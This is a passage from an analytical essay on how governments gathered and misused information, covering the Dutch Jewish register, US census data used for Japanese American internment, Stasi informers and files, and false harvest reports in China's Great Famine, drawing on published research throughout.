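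Griffioen and Zeller also report that regular Dutch police arrested almost 19 percent of all the Jews in the Netherlands, while Belgian police helped arrest 7 percent of those in Belgium. This 12-point difference is about a third of the gap between the two countries' death rates. Attributing that third to the police assumes that the Germans would not have caught the same people without local help, which is doubtful for at least some of them. The Dutch police also needed addresses, so the register accounts for part of their share of the gap.

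Tammes compared 21 occupied or collaborating countries and areas and found that death rates among Jews were somewhat higher where there was less registration, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Registration was not essential for a high death rate, since between 90 and 100 percent of Jews died in three places without general registration. In Denmark, where the Germans had no list, more than 90 percent survived, most of them by crossing to Sweden in boats. Among the places that registered their Jews beforehand, the death rate ranged from 18 percent in Bulgaria to 92 percent in Kavala, in Bulgarian-occupied Greece.

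Mass murder did not require lists. In much of eastern Europe, Jews lived close together, and local policemen or neighbours pointed them out to the killers. What happened there is weaker evidence about western cities, where fewer people were willing to point Jews out and an address list might have been the best substitute.

Comparing Dutch municipalities with one another avoids some of these problems, because they all used the same system. Croes calculated survival rates for 306 of them from registration lists and a memorial book. In Enschede, 52 percent of 1,264 registered Jews survived, compared with 19 percent of 260 in Winterswijk, another eastern town. Zeeland had the highest survival rate of any province, at 56 percent, even though its officials had begun listing Jews in June 1940, before anyone had ordered them to.

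Croes and Tammes found that fewer Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German, and more survived where there were more Catholics. A pro-German mayor made no significant difference. Croes suspects that the hunt for people in hiding mattered more than historians had realised. At least 12,000 hidden Jews were caught in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number had hidden.

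Tammes considers these local differences the stronger evidence against the idea that registration helped the killers. They show that being on the list did not by itself determine whether a person survived. But they can't show whether registration raised the death rate overall, because every Dutch municipality registered its Jews and there is no unregistered town for comparison. If the lists had raised the death rate by 20 percentage points everywhere, the gap between Enschede and Winterswijk would be the same. Tammes accepts that the high Dutch death rate seems partly due to registration, since most Jews received their summons, or a visit from the police, at an address taken from the registers.

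The Amsterdam data also weaken one argument for the register's importance. Seltzer and Anderson note that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands survived more often than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering. But Tammes studied people who were all on the list, and found that immigrants among them were still more likely to survive. When he held other characteristics constant, the estimated chance of survival was 34 percent for someone born abroad and 24 percent for someone born in the Netherlands. It was 63 percent for someone with a non-Jewish spouse, and 13 percent for an unskilled worker. The police could look up all of these people equally easily, but their access to money, exemptions and friends who could hide them differed greatly.

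The register probably made the deportations quicker and easier, though nobody has been able to measure by how much. Such a register was most dangerous when police would go to the addresses in it, and much less dangerous when they stopped going, as in France after September 1942.

### The United States census in 1942

Seltzer and Anderson survey ten cases in which states misused population data or statistical officials promoted systems that invited misuse. Six are from the Holocaust. Another is Rwanda, where the killers of 1994 could use identity cards and also plan with the population register's monthly counts by ethnic group. In the twentieth-century cases, they found that professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism explained officials' complicity better than ideology or fear. They count Lentz among the officials driven by professional zeal.

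The American case involved no invasion. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau issued the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry, based on the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for individual census tracts, small districts within a city or county. In February it sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the evacuation. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. The army removed more than 100,000 people from the West Coast and interned them in camps.

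The law required the bureau to keep census answers confidential, but this protected only information about identifiable individuals, which Seltzer and Anderson call microdata. They use mesodata to mean totals for areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground. Soldiers who know that eleven Japanese Americans live on a block can find them by knocking on doors. The bureau could therefore help with the internment while keeping to the letter of the law.

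Confidentiality may have kept the army from getting names during the removal. The bureau denied releasing any, and in 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that it had, though they later documented a release of names in 1943. Congress had by then set aside the legal protection in the Second War Powers Act of 1942. Even before that bill reached Congress, the bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had said he was willing to let defence officials check the census answers of individual Japanese Americans. Capt and Dedrick also campaigned unsuccessfully for a national population register, so the army never had anything like Lentz's cards.

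### Records that outlast their purpose

Both cases are examples of repurposing, the use of records for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. It was easy because the information already existed. People had stated their religion or race to a government they had some reason to trust, and they could not take the answer back when circumstances changed. The American government that collected the answers found a new use for them within two years. When the Dutch ministers fled to London in May 1940, they left instructions for senior civil servants to stay at their posts and cooperate with the occupiers, who then had both the registers and a staff who knew how to use them.

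An oracle would make old records useful for more purposes, since it could draw conclusions that the original clerks had no time or reason to draw. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to avoid collecting the information or destroy it in time, and destroying it is difficult once there are copies. After the war the Dutch authorities dropped religion from the register, and in April 1946 they told municipalities to send in the cards marked with a J for destruction. But many town halls had kept copies of the lists they had made for the German police. Decades later, Croes and Tammes used those copies to work out how many of the people listed had survived.

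## The Stasi's informers and files in East Germany

Lentz's cards recorded where people in the Netherlands lived and what religion they had given, but not what they thought of their government. The Ministry for State Security, usually called the Stasi, tried to find out what East Germans thought of theirs. It was both a secret police force and a foreign intelligence service, and its task was to keep the ruling Socialist Unity Party in power. Because people hide their views when they fear punishment, the Stasi tried to learn those views through people they trusted.

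The German Democratic Republic (GDR) was founded in the Soviet zone of occupied Germany in October 1949, and it set up the Stasi a few months later. In June 1953, strikes and protests that nobody had foreseen spread across the country, and Soviet troops helped crush them. The Stasi then expanded greatly. By 1961 some 2.7 million people, about a fifth of the population, had left for the West, and that year the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in.

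### Informers

The Stasi relied mainly on unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours, colleagues and sometimes their spouses. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, puts their number at 189,000 in 1989, a little over one percent of the GDR's 16.4 million people. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, give a lower count of 142,000 for the 1980s, some of whom only supplied logistical help. The informers who spied made up 0.38 percent of the population in the average county.

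Stasi officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away. Some recruits agreed out of conviction and others for advantages at work. The Stasi rarely forced anyone. Each informer regularly met an officer in secret. Informers had to go on living as normal friends and colleagues, since their information came from those relationships.

The Stasi also read the mail. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of documents from the Stasi's archive, staff in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at all 15 of the country's letter-sorting offices and filtered everything that passed through. From the 1970s they had machines to open and reseal the envelopes. Telephone taps were less useful against the general public because, as Jedlitschka points out, ordinary East Germans had no telephone. The taps mostly caught diplomats and international calls.

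### Identity checks, cases and card indexes

A Stasi officer who suspected someone could open an "operational identity check" and use informers to test the suspicion. If concrete evidence of what the Stasi called "negative-hostile" attitudes turned up, the person became the subject of an "operational case" and was watched more intensively. A case could end in prison, recruitment as an informer or covert measures against the person. A 1976 directive in the Stasi-Mediathek instructed unit heads to use identity checks purposefully to develop material for cases, so officers had a reason to confirm suspicions as well as to test them.

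In 1988 the Stasi office in the Thuringian town of Rudolstadt had an identity check open on a Protestant youth deacon, under the code name "Bruder" (brother). That January he had organised a prayer service for people arrested around a demonstration in Berlin. The Stasi's form on him listed his trade, his children's ages and his lack of party membership, and described him as one of the "reactionary" church officials in the district.

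A department at headquarters kept track of everyone on file. When an officer asked about a person, its staff looked up the name and established what dealings the Stasi already had with that person. They allowed only one active case per person, so that two units would not unknowingly work on the same target. Other indexes covered cases, code names, streets and the flats where officers met informers. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the twelve main indexes at headquarters held more than 18 million cards in 1989. The central index of people had entries on about six million, roughly a million of them West Germans. Their files ranged from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes.

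Many Stasi units kept their own indexes. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives* counts about 41 million cards from some 5,700 indexes. The Stasi began buying Siemens computers in the late 1960s and moved its index of names into a database in the 1970s. From 1981 it also stored individual reports about people and events electronically, but paper files and hand-kept cards remained essential to the end.

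The Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Not all of them handled files, as some were bodyguards or passport inspectors. Clerks could look up a named person, but finding everyone who fitted a description must have been far slower because the information was spread over thousands of indexes. An AI oracle that could read the whole archive would have removed most of that difficulty.

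### Repression as a classification task

Better information could make a secret police force more repressive or less. It exposes opponents officers would have missed, but it also clears people they wrongly suspected. Steinert (2023), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, argues that the effect depends on which mistake the rulers fear more.

He treats repression as a classification task with two options for each person: repress or do not repress. Imprisoning a real opponent is a true positive (*TP*). Imprisoning someone who is not an opponent is a false positive (*FP*), and leaving a real opponent undetected is a false negative (*FN*). Two standard measures then describe how well the regime chooses its targets:

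- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)
- recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Precision is the share of those imprisoned who really are opponents, and recall is the share of opponents who are in prison. Low precision may anger the population enough to cause a backlash, while low recall leaves opponents free to organise. Rulers who cannot tell opponents from everyone else can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

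Steinert borrows Wintrobe's distinction between two kinds of autocracy. Power-maximising rulers want to control everyone and tolerate no opposition, so they prioritise recall and imprison even people whose loyalty is unclear. Cost-minimising rulers want to enjoy office while spending as little as possible, so they prioritise precision and act only against confirmed opponents.

A simple rule shows why information affects the two so differently. Let *p* be the chance that a suspect is a real opponent, *a* the harm to the regime from leaving an opponent free, and *b* the harm to it from imprisoning anyone else. The regime does better by imprisoning the suspect when *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, which is the same as

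*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If rulers think missing an opponent is ten times worse than imprisoning the wrong person, they will imprison anyone with more than a 9 percent chance of being an opponent. If they think imprisoning the wrong person is ten times worse, they need to be about 91 percent sure that someone is an opponent before imprisoning them.

Suppose 100 people are suspects, 20 of whom are real opponents. At first the officers cannot tell which ones are. Then informers narrow the search to 30 people, including 18 of the 20 opponents. Finally, the officers learn whether each suspect is an opponent.

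| What officers know | Arrests if rulers mainly fear missing opponents | Arrests if rulers mainly fear arresting the wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| **Only that all 100 are suspects** | 100 (precision 20%, recall 100%) | 0 |
| **Which 30 are the likeliest** | 30 (precision 60%, recall 90%) | 0 |
| **The truth about everyone** | 20 (precision and recall 100%) | 20 |

As information improves, the first regime imprisons fewer people, the second imprisons more, and both end up repressing selectively. Steinert borrowed the idea from research on civil wars, where armies that cannot tell rebels from villagers may attack whole districts and drive the survivors to join the rebels.

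The example assumes that every opponent is already a suspect. Informers may also discover opponents whom nobody had suspected, so better information reduces the number of arrests only if it clears more people than it exposes. Even when the first regime makes fewer arrests, it still imprisons all 20 real opponents, and it no longer makes enemies of the other 80 people and their families.

### Political imprisonment in the counties, 1984 to 1988

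The GDR is a good place to test the theory, because Steinert considers it a prime example of a power-maximising regime. It imprisoned between 200,000 and 250,000 people for political reasons over forty years. Steinert used the Stasi's database of prisoners and counted people as political prisoners if they were convicted of crimes against the state, illegal border crossing or a few similar offences. All the Stasi's county offices had the same powers to imprison people, but some used them much more often than others.

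Steinert first measured information by the number of informers per inhabitant, counting only the kinds of informer who mainly spied on people, about 62 percent of the total. But this measure is the same whether a county's ten informers watch one suspect or fifty. He therefore used records in the Berlin archive to count the identity checks each county office had open, and divided the number of informers by that count. Identity checks covered people whose loyalty was still in doubt, so a high ratio should mean that officers knew a lot about each of them.

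He compared informers at the end of one year with political imprisonment, adjusted for population, in the next. He controlled for economic and social conditions and for the number of operational cases, as a sign of how much opposition the Stasi believed there was. On both measures, counties with more informers imprisoned fewer people. Going from low to high infiltration meant about five fewer political imprisonments on average. The result held when he accounted for tapped telephones and bugged flats, and when he excluded Leipzig in 1988, which had an unusually large number of political prisoners.

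The Stasi probably sent more informers to places with more dissent, where imprisonment would tend to be higher anyway, so the true reduction may be larger than the estimate. The ratio of informers to checks could also mislead, because an office that distrusted everybody would open many checks, which lowers the ratio, and might also imprison many people regardless of what its informers reported. The simpler measure of informers per inhabitant avoids this problem and gave the same result.

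Steinert also ran a test using the strength of West German television signals, which influenced how much opposition the Stasi expected and so how many informers it recruited. He regards the result as only suggestive, because the test assumes that the signals had no other effect on imprisonment once he had accounted for the Stasi's view of local dissent.

A more serious objection is that informers may have prevented the offences. People who know someone is watching may keep quiet or give up a plan to escape, and then there is nobody to imprison. Steinert replies that this would require East Germans to know how heavily the Stasi watched their county compared with others. A former political prisoner told him that people knew who the informers were only in exceptional cases.

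*Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) provides some contrary evidence. In a 2018 survey, people from counties with more informers were more likely to say they had noticed the spying and that someone had denounced them to the Stasi. Some of them may have learned this only from their files after 1990, so the survey does not establish what they knew at the time. The link between informers and fewer prisoners is fairly solid, but it is uncertain how much of it came from clearing innocent suspects.

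Steinert also cautions that the pattern may hold only where the police already know a great deal, and research on China has found the opposite.

### Silent repression

The Stasi also harassed opponents while hiding its own role. It called this *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", and scholars call it silent repression. Officers sent anonymous love letters and compromising pictures to break up marriages, spread rumours inside dissident groups, and had employers demote people. They also entered flats and moved or removed objects so that the occupants would feel they were losing control. Several victims killed themselves. The 1976 directive listed approved methods, including false statements to ruin a person's reputation and anonymous letters and telephone calls.

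Steinert gives two reasons why better-informed police would use this kind of harassment more. First, prison deters others because people can see it, but police with a reputation for finding everyone already deter people and need fewer public examples. Second, harassment requires detailed knowledge and people close to the target, and an office with many informers has both. Harassment also lets the regime avoid the anger that visible punishment causes.

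The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence on imprisonment. Counties with more informers per inhabitant used more decomposition measures. The relationship was less certain when Steinert measured informers per identity check, and this second result did not hold when he filled in missing records with statistical estimates. Neither measure was statistically significant in models that also used changes within counties over time. Causation may also have run partly the other way, since an office that planned to break up a group would have recruited informers inside it.

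The Stasi-Mediathek explains the growth of silent methods differently. From the 1950s on, the party wanted to avoid Western criticism of its human rights record, and it hoped for Western help with its failing finances. A Stasi draft from about 1978 recommended treating dissent as ordinary crime, or using measures outside the criminal law, to counter the claim that the GDR prosecuted people for their opinions. This explains the national trend over time well, but it does not explain the differences between counties, which all faced the same Western opinion. Both explanations may therefore be right.

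An oracle could be especially useful for silent repression. It might work out from a thick file which rumour would end a particular friendship, which otherwise takes an experienced officer many hours. Someone the target trusts would still have to spread the rumour.

### The effects on trust and income

Lichter and colleagues asked whether the spying affected people after the regime had gone. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already poorer or less trusting. So they used an oddity of the GDR. The state controlled almost everything centrally, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border might therefore be alike in most ways but have different numbers of informers.

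In simplified form, their model is

*Y* = α + β*S* + ν + controls + ε

where *Y* is an outcome such as a person's income, *S* is the share of informers in the county where that person lived before the Wall fell, and ν is a constant for each pair of neighbouring counties. The last term, ε, covers everything else. Because of ν, the estimate of β comes only from differences between neighbours.

One county in a pair might still have had more informers for local reasons, such as a protest movement. Lichter and colleagues therefore combined the border comparison with an instrument, a variable that affects the number of informers but should not affect the outcome in any other way. They used the average share of informers in the rest of the county's district, which isolates the part of the difference that came from the district office's general policy.

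The outcomes come from a survey that has followed the same East Germans since June 1990. One standard deviation more spying, or about 14 extra informers per 10,000 people, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th. It also lowered monthly income among those in work by 84 euros, about the loss expected from 0.6 fewer years at school, and added 1.4 percentage points to the share of time people spent unemployed. People from more heavily watched counties were also less likely to intend to vote or to start a business.

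Education seems to have been one of the main links. The Stasi had universities reject students it suspected, and Lichter and colleagues think that people who trust others less may also invest less in their own training.

Two checks support these results. The neighbouring counties did not differ significantly in population, industry or the other characteristics tested, and the later spying was unrelated to differences in unemployment or voting in the 1920s and 1930s. But the jump at the district borders was small. The share of informers differed by 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties in different districts, compared with 0.121 between neighbours in the same district.

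D'Acunto and colleagues used a similar border comparison, without the instrument, and found no significant effect on household income or university education, and no link with trust. They did find lasting conformity. People from heavily watched counties were more likely to keep their money in fixed-interest savings, less likely to borrow and less likely to hold extreme political views. The two studies measured income differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Together they are fairly strong evidence that the spying had some lasting effect on people, but the estimate of 84 euros a month is much less certain.

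Either way, these effects came from recruiting people to spy on their friends and colleagues. An oracle could read informers' reports but not produce them, so a ruler who wanted such reports would have to keep using informers, with the same effects, or find another source.

### Why the regime fell in 1989

Every Stasi county office kept an up-to-date list of people to arrest in a crisis, and Rudolstadt's included the youth deacon. The form for each person had a photograph and a sketch of the house, and noted whether the bell was at the street door or the door of the flat. Each arrest team was to have a car, a radio, two submachine guns, handcuffs and something to write with. Holiday camps, inns and exhibition halls were to be ready for the prisoners within 8 to 12 hours. The leadership never put the plan into effect when the crisis came in the autumn of 1989.

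Weekly demonstrations began in Leipzig on 4 September and spread through the country. The Stasi kept counting them, and between mid-October and November it recorded almost 400 demonstrations with more than two million participants. The Wall opened on 9 November, and in January 1990 the government had to dissolve the Stasi.

Jedlitschka, an archivist who works on the files, rejects the explanation that the Stasi had collected more than it could process. He thinks its system for storing and distributing information worked extremely well until the end. The thousands of separate indexes suggest that some knowledge was hard to combine, but they do not show that the leadership lacked warning.

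Jedlitschka instead blames the party's elderly leaders. They did not react to the Stasi's reports in time and gave it no clear goals, and its staff lost direction and motivation. This is plausible, but it does not explain what more attentive leaders could have done. The reports described a population tired of economic stagnation and party rule. To act on them, the leaders would have had to either make reforms that threatened the party's power or use force against very large crowds.

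Force had worked in 1953 because the Soviet Union supplied it. Steinert and Dworschak (2023), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, regard the loss of that support as a key condition for the revolution. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, had made clear that his country would no longer intervene in its satellites. This weakened the East German leaders and encouraged their opponents. In Kuran's terms, people who would protest only if it seemed reasonably safe now needed to see fewer others in the street before joining.

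The GDR still had soldiers and police, and the Chinese government had shown in June that a Communist state could shoot protesters without foreign help. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the forces there let them pass. Local party officials had asked Berlin for instructions but received no clear answer in time, which fits Jedlitschka's account of leaders who could not decide. It is harder to say whether those forces would have obeyed an order to fire, because nobody gave one.

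Past repression had also made some people readier to protest. Steinert and Dworschak studied 69 counties and found that a county with 60 political prisoners between 1985 and 1988 joined the protests about a week earlier than one with 9. They adjusted for the number of people the Stasi regarded as dissidents, although that number may not fully capture how discontented each county was. Former prisoners said in interviews that their arrests had angered friends and colleagues.

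Overload is the weakest of these explanations, and the problem an oracle would have handled best. The loss of Soviet backing and the leaders' indecision fit together, since using force was much riskier without Soviet troops. The regime had collected, recorded and interpreted enough information to know it was in trouble, but it failed at the last two of the five stages, deciding and acting. A better adviser might have persuaded the leaders to make concessions earlier. By October, however, there were far too many people in the streets for the regime to control them with arrest lists.

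### The opening of the files

Stasi staff began shredding and burning their files in the autumn of 1989. Citizens saw the smoke and occupied Stasi offices across the country to stop them. About 111 kilometres of files survived, along with some 15,500 bags and boxes of torn paper. The archive's staff have so far pieced together about 1.67 million pages and cards from the torn paper. Much of the electronic data did not survive. In February 1990 the GDR's Council of Ministers ordered the data carriers destroyed, and activists saved only about 20,000 disks, tapes and other devices.

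Germans then debated what to do with the files, which the Stasi had often compiled illegally, even under East German law. Victims wanted to know what had happened to them, but the files also contained private facts about other people. The Stasi Records Act of 20 December 1991 gave people the right to see their own files and learn the real names of those who had informed on them. They can get copies, with information about other victims blacked out, but cannot read anyone else's file. The law put the archive under an independent commissioner elected by parliament, because the public would not have trusted a government ministry with it.

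Public employers could use the files to screen out former informers, prosecutors could use them as evidence, and victims could use them to support claims for pensions or compensation. The files were again being repurposed, but this time the people the Stasi had watched benefited. Jedlitschka says that no country had ever opened secret police files so widely. According to the Stasi Records Archive's *Access to Records*, more than 1.5 million people have gained access to their own files since 1992. D'Acunto and colleagues found that people from counties with more informers were considerably more likely to have looked at theirs.

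## False harvest reports and China's famine of 1959 to 1961

East Germany's leaders failed to act on fairly accurate reports in 1989. Thirty years earlier, the Chinese government collected harvest figures from villages all over the country and acted on them vigorously, but the figures were badly wrong. Between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside, died in the famine that followed.

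### Counting everything

After taking power in 1949, the Chinese Communists adopted Soviet ideas about statistics. According to *The Mean-ness of Statistics* (Ghosh, 2022), they believed that Marxist theory had already established the stages through which every society would pass, so chance had no role in social life and methods based on probability were unsuitable for studying it. That ruled out random sampling, in which statisticians measure a few places chosen by lot and estimate the total from them. Officials instead tried to count everything through regular reports from every part of the economy. Full counts were not in themselves unusual, since the US Department of Agriculture still relied on them in the 1930s. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who visited in the summer of 1957, thought China's data "appreciably better" than India's in coverage and accuracy.

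But a full count is accurate only if the people who fill in the forms report accurately. With random sampling, a small team from the capital could have measured some fields itself and compared the results with the reports. Chinese statisticians started learning the technique from India because full counts were not producing reliable figures for agriculture. Then in 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very rapid industrial growth, and the statistical service rejected both full counts and random sampling. Its investigators now had to pick places they considered typical and study them in person, an approach that came from Mao's ideas about social research. Mind Matters' *What Happened When 1950s China Dreamed of “Total Information”?* (2020) quotes Ghosh's judgment that this left the service with "no reliable means to check its own data".

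The statistical service was also losing staff and independence. A political purge in 1957 had sent many able officials, including statisticians, to re-education. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices and relied on local bureaus. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how these bureaus came under the full control of local leaders. Those leaders had seen doubters punished. In 1958 Mao made the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun confess to excessive caution, and the party removed the leader of Henan province for the same reason.

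### From the village to Beijing and back

On 8 June 1958 the *People's Daily* reported that a collective in Henan called Satellite had harvested 2,105 jin of wheat per mu, or about 16 tonnes per hectare. *Satellite as method* (Cao, 2025) records that four days later the newspaper credited the same collective with 3,530 jin. Other places claimed records too, and people called each new one a satellite, after the Soviet Sputnik. By September a claim from Guangdong had reached 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 45 kilograms per square metre.

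*Is Lying Contagious?* (Xu and Tian, 2020) uses newspaper archives to trace how false harvest claims spread from county to county. It interprets the claims as a way for local officials to show loyalty to their superiors, and finds that they spread mainly between places close both geographically and politically. Some of the pressure came directly from Beijing. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) finds that from 1958 the central government gave most counties unrealistically high grain yield targets, which varied by location. Higher targets led the state to take too much grain, which contributed to the famine.

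An invented example shows how modest lies can add up. A village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and needs 70 for food, seed and animals. The state takes 30 percent of what it believes the village grew. Officials at four levels each raise the figure by a fifth before passing it on, and Beijing, suspecting exaggeration, cuts the final figure by a quarter.

| Step (invented figures) | Tonnes |
|---|---|
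| True harvest | 100 |
| Village's report | 120 |
| Commune's report | 144 |
| County's report | 173 |
| Province's report | 207 |
| Beijing's estimate | 156 |
| Grain quota sent back to the village | 47 |
| Grain left in the village | 53 |

The village would have kept the 70 tonnes it needed if officials had reported the harvest honestly. Instead, it is 17 tonnes short, even though no official raised the figure by more than a fifth and Beijing did not believe the total.

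The real exaggerations were larger. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that overstated their 1958 output. Jilin overstated its output the least, by 13 percent, while Shandong reported 50 million tonnes instead of about 12 million. In November, Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst, but the actual harvest was about 200 million.

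By then, China's leaders had begun to worry about what to do with so much grain. In 1959 the country planted about a tenth less land with grain and exported 4.16 million tonnes of it, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. The harvest fell by 15 percent that year.

### Why the best farmland suffered most

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that even this smaller harvest should have been enough to prevent mass starvation. They converted the grain of 19 provinces into calories. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people still had an average of 2,329 calories each per day. Allowing for children and old people, they estimated that the average person needed 804 calories a day to stay alive, and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth.

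The lower figure is uncertain because there is little evidence about the minimum number of calories people need to survive, but the average was above the higher figure too. The official data may still overstate the harvest, even after later corrections. But the state would have had to take 73 percent of the 1959 harvest to bring the rural average below the survival level, and it recorded taking 24 percent. Some villages must therefore have been left with far less than others.

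Meng and colleagues found that death rates during the famine were higher where people grew more grain per head, a pattern that did not appear in normal years. They did not trust the harvest figures from the Great Leap, so they estimated each province's output from its weather, land and rural population, based on how these related to output in other years. They also checked 511 counties using the 1990 census, which officials in 1960 could not have falsified, by counting how many people born in each year were still alive. Counties with better natural conditions for growing grain had fewer surviving people born in the famine years.

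Their explanation is that the state fixed each area's grain quota before the harvest and could not easily change it. Let *P* be the amount of grain an area actually grows per person, *E* the amount planners expect, and *c* the amount they mean to leave for people to eat. The quota is *E* − *c*, so the area keeps

*P* − (*E* − *c*) = *c* − (*E* − *P*)

When the harvest falls short of the forecast, the entire shortfall therefore comes out of local people's food. The forecasts were usually out of date, because verifying a harvest often took more than a year and planners had to work from figures at least two years old.

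Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tonnes of food. Harvests are 20 percent lower in one year out of five. The planners know this and set fixed quotas that give everyone the same amount on average.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A (good land) | Region B (poorer land) | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal harvest** | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| **Bad harvest** | 200 | 136 | 0 |
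| **Taken or given by the state** | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| **Food in a normal year** | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| **Food in a bad year** | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tonnes and needs only 300, yet people in region A go hungry. The harvest falls by the same percentage in regions A and B, but region A loses 50 tonnes while region B loses 34, and region A still has to deliver its full quota.

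Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, though they describe the calculation as crude. They also checked whether productive provinces had simply carried out the Great Leap more fanatically, and found that, if anything, those provinces had been less zealous. But they cite work by James Kung and Shuo Chen that attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to radical provincial leaders who took more grain.

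Fixed quotas were meant to reduce the incentive to lie about the harvest in either direction, since a year's quota did not depend on that year's report. Before the Great Leap, village leaders had often underreported their grain to keep some back. But fixed quotas also prevented a truthful report of a bad harvest from reducing the quota in time.

### Rigid quotas or false reports

On this account, many people would have died even if every official had been honest, because the truth would have reached the planners too late. Fan and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the quota system had adjusted to bad harvests before. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, the state cut the grain it took there from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in 0.45 million. From 1954 to 1962, provinces whose harvests fell usually had to deliver less, except in 1959 and 1960, when Beijing had been told that harvests were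 excellent.

Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain, controlled by different officials, to find out who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages that were short of food. In 1959 and 1960 they sold more back where the famine was worse, so they evidently knew about it. The central government did not reduce transfers out of the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959, 10 million in 1960, and 2 million in 1961, after national relief had begun.

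This comparison is good evidence about the provinces but weaker evidence about Beijing, because the same pattern would have appeared if leaders there had known of the famine and accepted it. The historian Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of what was happening and demanded more grain anyway. At a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, Mao told the party to take up to a third of the harvest. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were the party's main supporters, so letting millions of them die would have been politically suicidal, and that Mao eventually reversed most of his policies.

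Some warnings reached the capital. In 1959 a few local officials reported shortages. The central government told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap at a party meeting in Lushan, and Mao purged him. Officials elsewhere concluded that criticism was dangerous. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Fan and colleagues say that Mao learned of it only on 24 October 1960. He then asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted the official reports, though he had spent two years punishing people who contradicted them.

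Rigid quotas explain why people in the most productive areas were the most likely to die, which exaggeration alone does not. Exaggeration explains why the government sowed less grain, exported more and sent no relief for two years. The two problems also made each other worse, because any false figure that survived verification raised the next forecast, *E*, and so the quota. Meng and colleagues accept this, but argue that a flexible system would still have prevented the excessive quotas by adjusting them after the harvest. That would have required a true harvest figure, which few officials would have dared to send after Lushan.

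### Complaints and internal reports

Other communist governments were better informed, as was China's at other times. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov's book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) draws on the archives of Bulgaria's Communist Party, state security service and news agency, and on comparable Chinese documents. All three Bulgarian organisations gave leaders confidential reports on popular discontent. In a 2023 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Dimitrov distinguished between information that a regime extracts, mainly through surveillance, and information that people volunteer, mainly through complaints.

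Dimitrov considers complaints the more reliable kind of information. People who suspect that someone is watching them may pretend to be content, which Kuran described as preference falsification. But people who write to the authorities about unpaid wages or a leaking flat want something done, so they have no reason to hide their dissatisfaction. They may exaggerate, but exaggerated complaints are less dangerous to a ruler than hearing no bad news at all.

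Complaints inform a government only if people expect an answer. They became rarer as the East European regimes approached collapse, although Dimitrov had expected them to multiply. Officials at the time saw the decline as a loss of trust, and people who had stopped writing letters eventually protested. Xi Zhongxun, a senior Chinese leader and the father of Xi Jinping, similarly said that more complaints meant more trust. China nevertheless had the lowest rate of complaints of the communist countries Dimitrov compared. In China and Bulgaria, ethnic and religious minorities complained little and the police could recruit few informers among them, so the governments knew less about these groups and relied more on repression.

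A regime also needs to be able to use what it learns. Dimitrov argues that this takes enough economic growth to pay for concessions, and enough fear that the police need to punish only a few people. In the 1980s, Bulgaria's leaders knew in great detail how unpopular they were, but by then they had neither the growth nor the fear, and their regime fell at about the same time as East Germany's.

His evidence concerns what people thought of their government, not how much grain they had grown, so it does not show that complaints would have corrected the harvest figures. But leaders in Beijing could at least have learned from a hungry village's letter that something was wrong. In 1959 such news had few ways to get past local officials. The state had closed the private grain markets, so no rise in prices could reveal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated record harvests, and local officials staged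 what visiting leaders saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, learned how bad things were by spending two months in his home area in Hunan in early 1961.

### Where the record went wrong

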